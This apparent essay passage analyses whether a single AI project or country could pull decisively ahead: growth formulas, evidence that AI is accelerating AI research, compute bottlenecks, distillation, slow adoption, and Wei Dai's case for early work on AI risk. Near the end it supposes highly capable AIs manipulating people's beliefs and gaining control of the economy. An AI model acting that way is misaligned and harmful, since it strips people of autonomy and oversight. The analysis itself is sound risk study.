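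Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, their outputs are 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, and 20 and 1.8 after 45 years. The smaller country is always exactly 50 years behind, like the second car, but its output drops from half of the larger country's to less than a tenth.

This assumes that the countries don't trade. If the United States has 25% of world output and everyone else trades with one another, the other 75% acts as one large economy and outgrows the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to win this way. Forethought thinks it is plausible that whoever leads in AI would reach that share.

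Forethought found a more convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, which is that other countries would copy its technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, and most of those are in other countries. If an American system tells German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, Germany ends up with the robots. Forethought concluded that the leading country could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

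A company would have a harder time because it owns so little of the world's physical capital. Forethought imagined a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. If it has nine months before a rival catches up, it must double its physical capital every month to overtake the rest of the world. If doubling takes a year, it will have only $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI can do everything people can, but later added that faster growth seemed more plausible after a burst of AI progress.

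### AI is speeding up AI research

All this depends on growth becoming very fast. In November 2026 there was good evidence that AI research, at least, had sped up.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

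When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR thought the measurements could explain why Anthropic seemed to be pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The argument has three steps:

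1. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double it to four without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumed that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so algorithms improve two to three times as fast only if researchers do four to nine times as much.
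3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep rising. Cotra put the increase needed by late 2026 at about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold increase. Such reports are easy to exaggerate, and the tenfold figure depends on simple assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, more concretely, that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't always mean more progress. The company was handing a growing share of development to AI, but AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people.

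Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Forethought notes that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that o1 did better when it had more computing power to think with. The whole industry could then benefit from the same idea.

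### Can computing power stop an intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, without any new chips. Yudkowsky's recursive self-improvement is the best-known version of this loop. A common objection is that experiments would still take computing power, so a laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers might have too few computers for most of them to run experiments at once.

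Economists can describe this with a formula in which L is the amount of research work and C is the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today:

speed of software progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(LC), which is Cotra's assumption. The further ρ is below zero, the harder it is for extra researchers to make up for a shortage of computing power.

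| ρ | Speed with 10 times the research work | Speed with unlimited research work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times today's | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in which ρ is −0.2 and even unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. At that limit, a year of today's progress would still take only about 12 days. The paper also quotes Epoch AI's admission that there is no good estimate of ρ.

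The table shows why the acceleration so far can't settle the question. With ten times as much research work, the four cases give fairly similar speeds, so a laboratory whose algorithms now improve twice as fast could be near its limit or only at the start of a much larger acceleration.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that with more researchers, a project could design its experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones, so it would need fewer. Epoch AI notes, however, that some innovations, such as the transformer, have a larger effect in larger models. AI researchers who can run only small experiments may miss them.

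Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck might not be visible until a laboratory gets close to it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that both sides of the debate rely on much shakier data than most people realise.

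A shortage of computing power would make a local explosion by a small project less likely, but it would help whoever already has the most chips. Rivals can't copy a data centre the way they can copy a stolen algorithm, which costs them almost nothing.

### Can a leader keep its secrets?

Hanson's point that secrecy costs a project sales may matter less if someone else funds the project. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and that its parent company covered the losses. But if the economy doubles every three months and a project's funding stays the same, that funding will fall to a sixteenth of its original share of the economy within a year.

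The company could instead sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. That brings in money, but it also allows distillation, in which a rival trains another model on large numbers of the AI's answers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

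Either way, the accusations support Hanson's view that useful AI is hard to keep to oneself. But distillation works only on models that a rival can use. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and a rival needs two months to distil it, the rival is about five months behind. If the laboratory never sells access, the rival cannot distil the model.

Ordinary leaks may also become rarer as AI does more of the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that when AI systems hold all the important secrets, rivals will have no human researchers to hire or bribe, and thought a project further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. This depends on the AI systems keeping the secrets and people being willing to leave the research to them. In 2026, people were still working in every leading laboratory.

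Rivals can also make the same discovery without any leak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

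If only one company knew how to break widely used cryptography, it might be able to read its rivals' research and its enemies' military plans. These weaknesses may be much less serious, but the case shows that keeping a method secret doesn't stop a competitor from finding another way to the same result. A secret's value depends partly on how soon that happens. If the second company is a week behind, the first has little time to use its advantage, but a year might be enough.

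The case is less reassuring for everyone else, because two leading companies now have knowledge that most of the world lacks, and the next discovery of this kind may come to only one company. Both companies plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will probably take longer to replace their old systems.

### How slowly will AI spread?

Replacing old systems is slow, and some researchers think this will limit the effects of AI in general. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if AI research speeds up a great deal.

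They distinguish new AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity. Factories gained little by simply replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

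Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because mistakes on the road can kill people.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a six-month lead in AI methods doesn't give a project a six-month lead in power. The project still has to build products, persuade people to use them and test them where mistakes have serious consequences. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where a decisive advantage might matter most.

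*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, argues that the boldest users will set the pace, rather than the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories know how to use AI and face little regulation, so they can use a new model at once.

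The two sides agree that AI will take over research gradually, without one sudden moment of self-improvement. But the AI Futures Project thinks gradual change can still be extremely fast. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though its height doesn't jump from one millimetre to the next.

The speed-up at Anthropic supports the AI Futures Project's view of laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about hospitals, factories and armies, where new tools face more obstacles. But slow adoption doesn't always prevent a large lead. If two companies get the same AI on the same day, and one reorganises all its work within a month while the other takes five years, the first can get far ahead without any secret technology.

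### Reasons for urgency without a local explosion

In 2017 Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, the local explosion was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that time. Wei Dai, who had questioned whether narrow services could keep AI safe, drafted a reply that year and published it after reading Hanson's response to Drexler. Dai's reply gave several reasons to start work on AI risk early even if many AI projects stay about equally strong.

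Hanson expected property rights to protect people, but Wei Dai doubted that those rights would hold if AIs became far more capable than humans. AIs could also gain control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but leaves people little time to react. Even people who kept their property might lose control of their own minds, because highly capable AIs could be very good at changing what people believe and want.

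Competition between projects might even make things worse. Safe values are an extra requirement for an AI's designers to meet, and Wei Dai thought meeting it would probably make the AI much more expensive to build and run. If companies release cheaper, less safe systems first, the safer ones may never catch up.

Hanson answered that waiting makes sense if there will be a clear warning, because money saved now will grow and people will later know more about the systems they have to make safe. He also thought human-level AI was far off. Christiano had estimated a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them.

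Wei Dai replied that waiting made little sense. Keeping researchers off the problem now would not produce more of them later. Saving money now would add little, because once the danger is obvious, there will probably be plenty of funding but too few people who know how to use it. Wei Dai also thought the safest approaches might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, in which case waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI was ten years away would mean starting 90 years too late.
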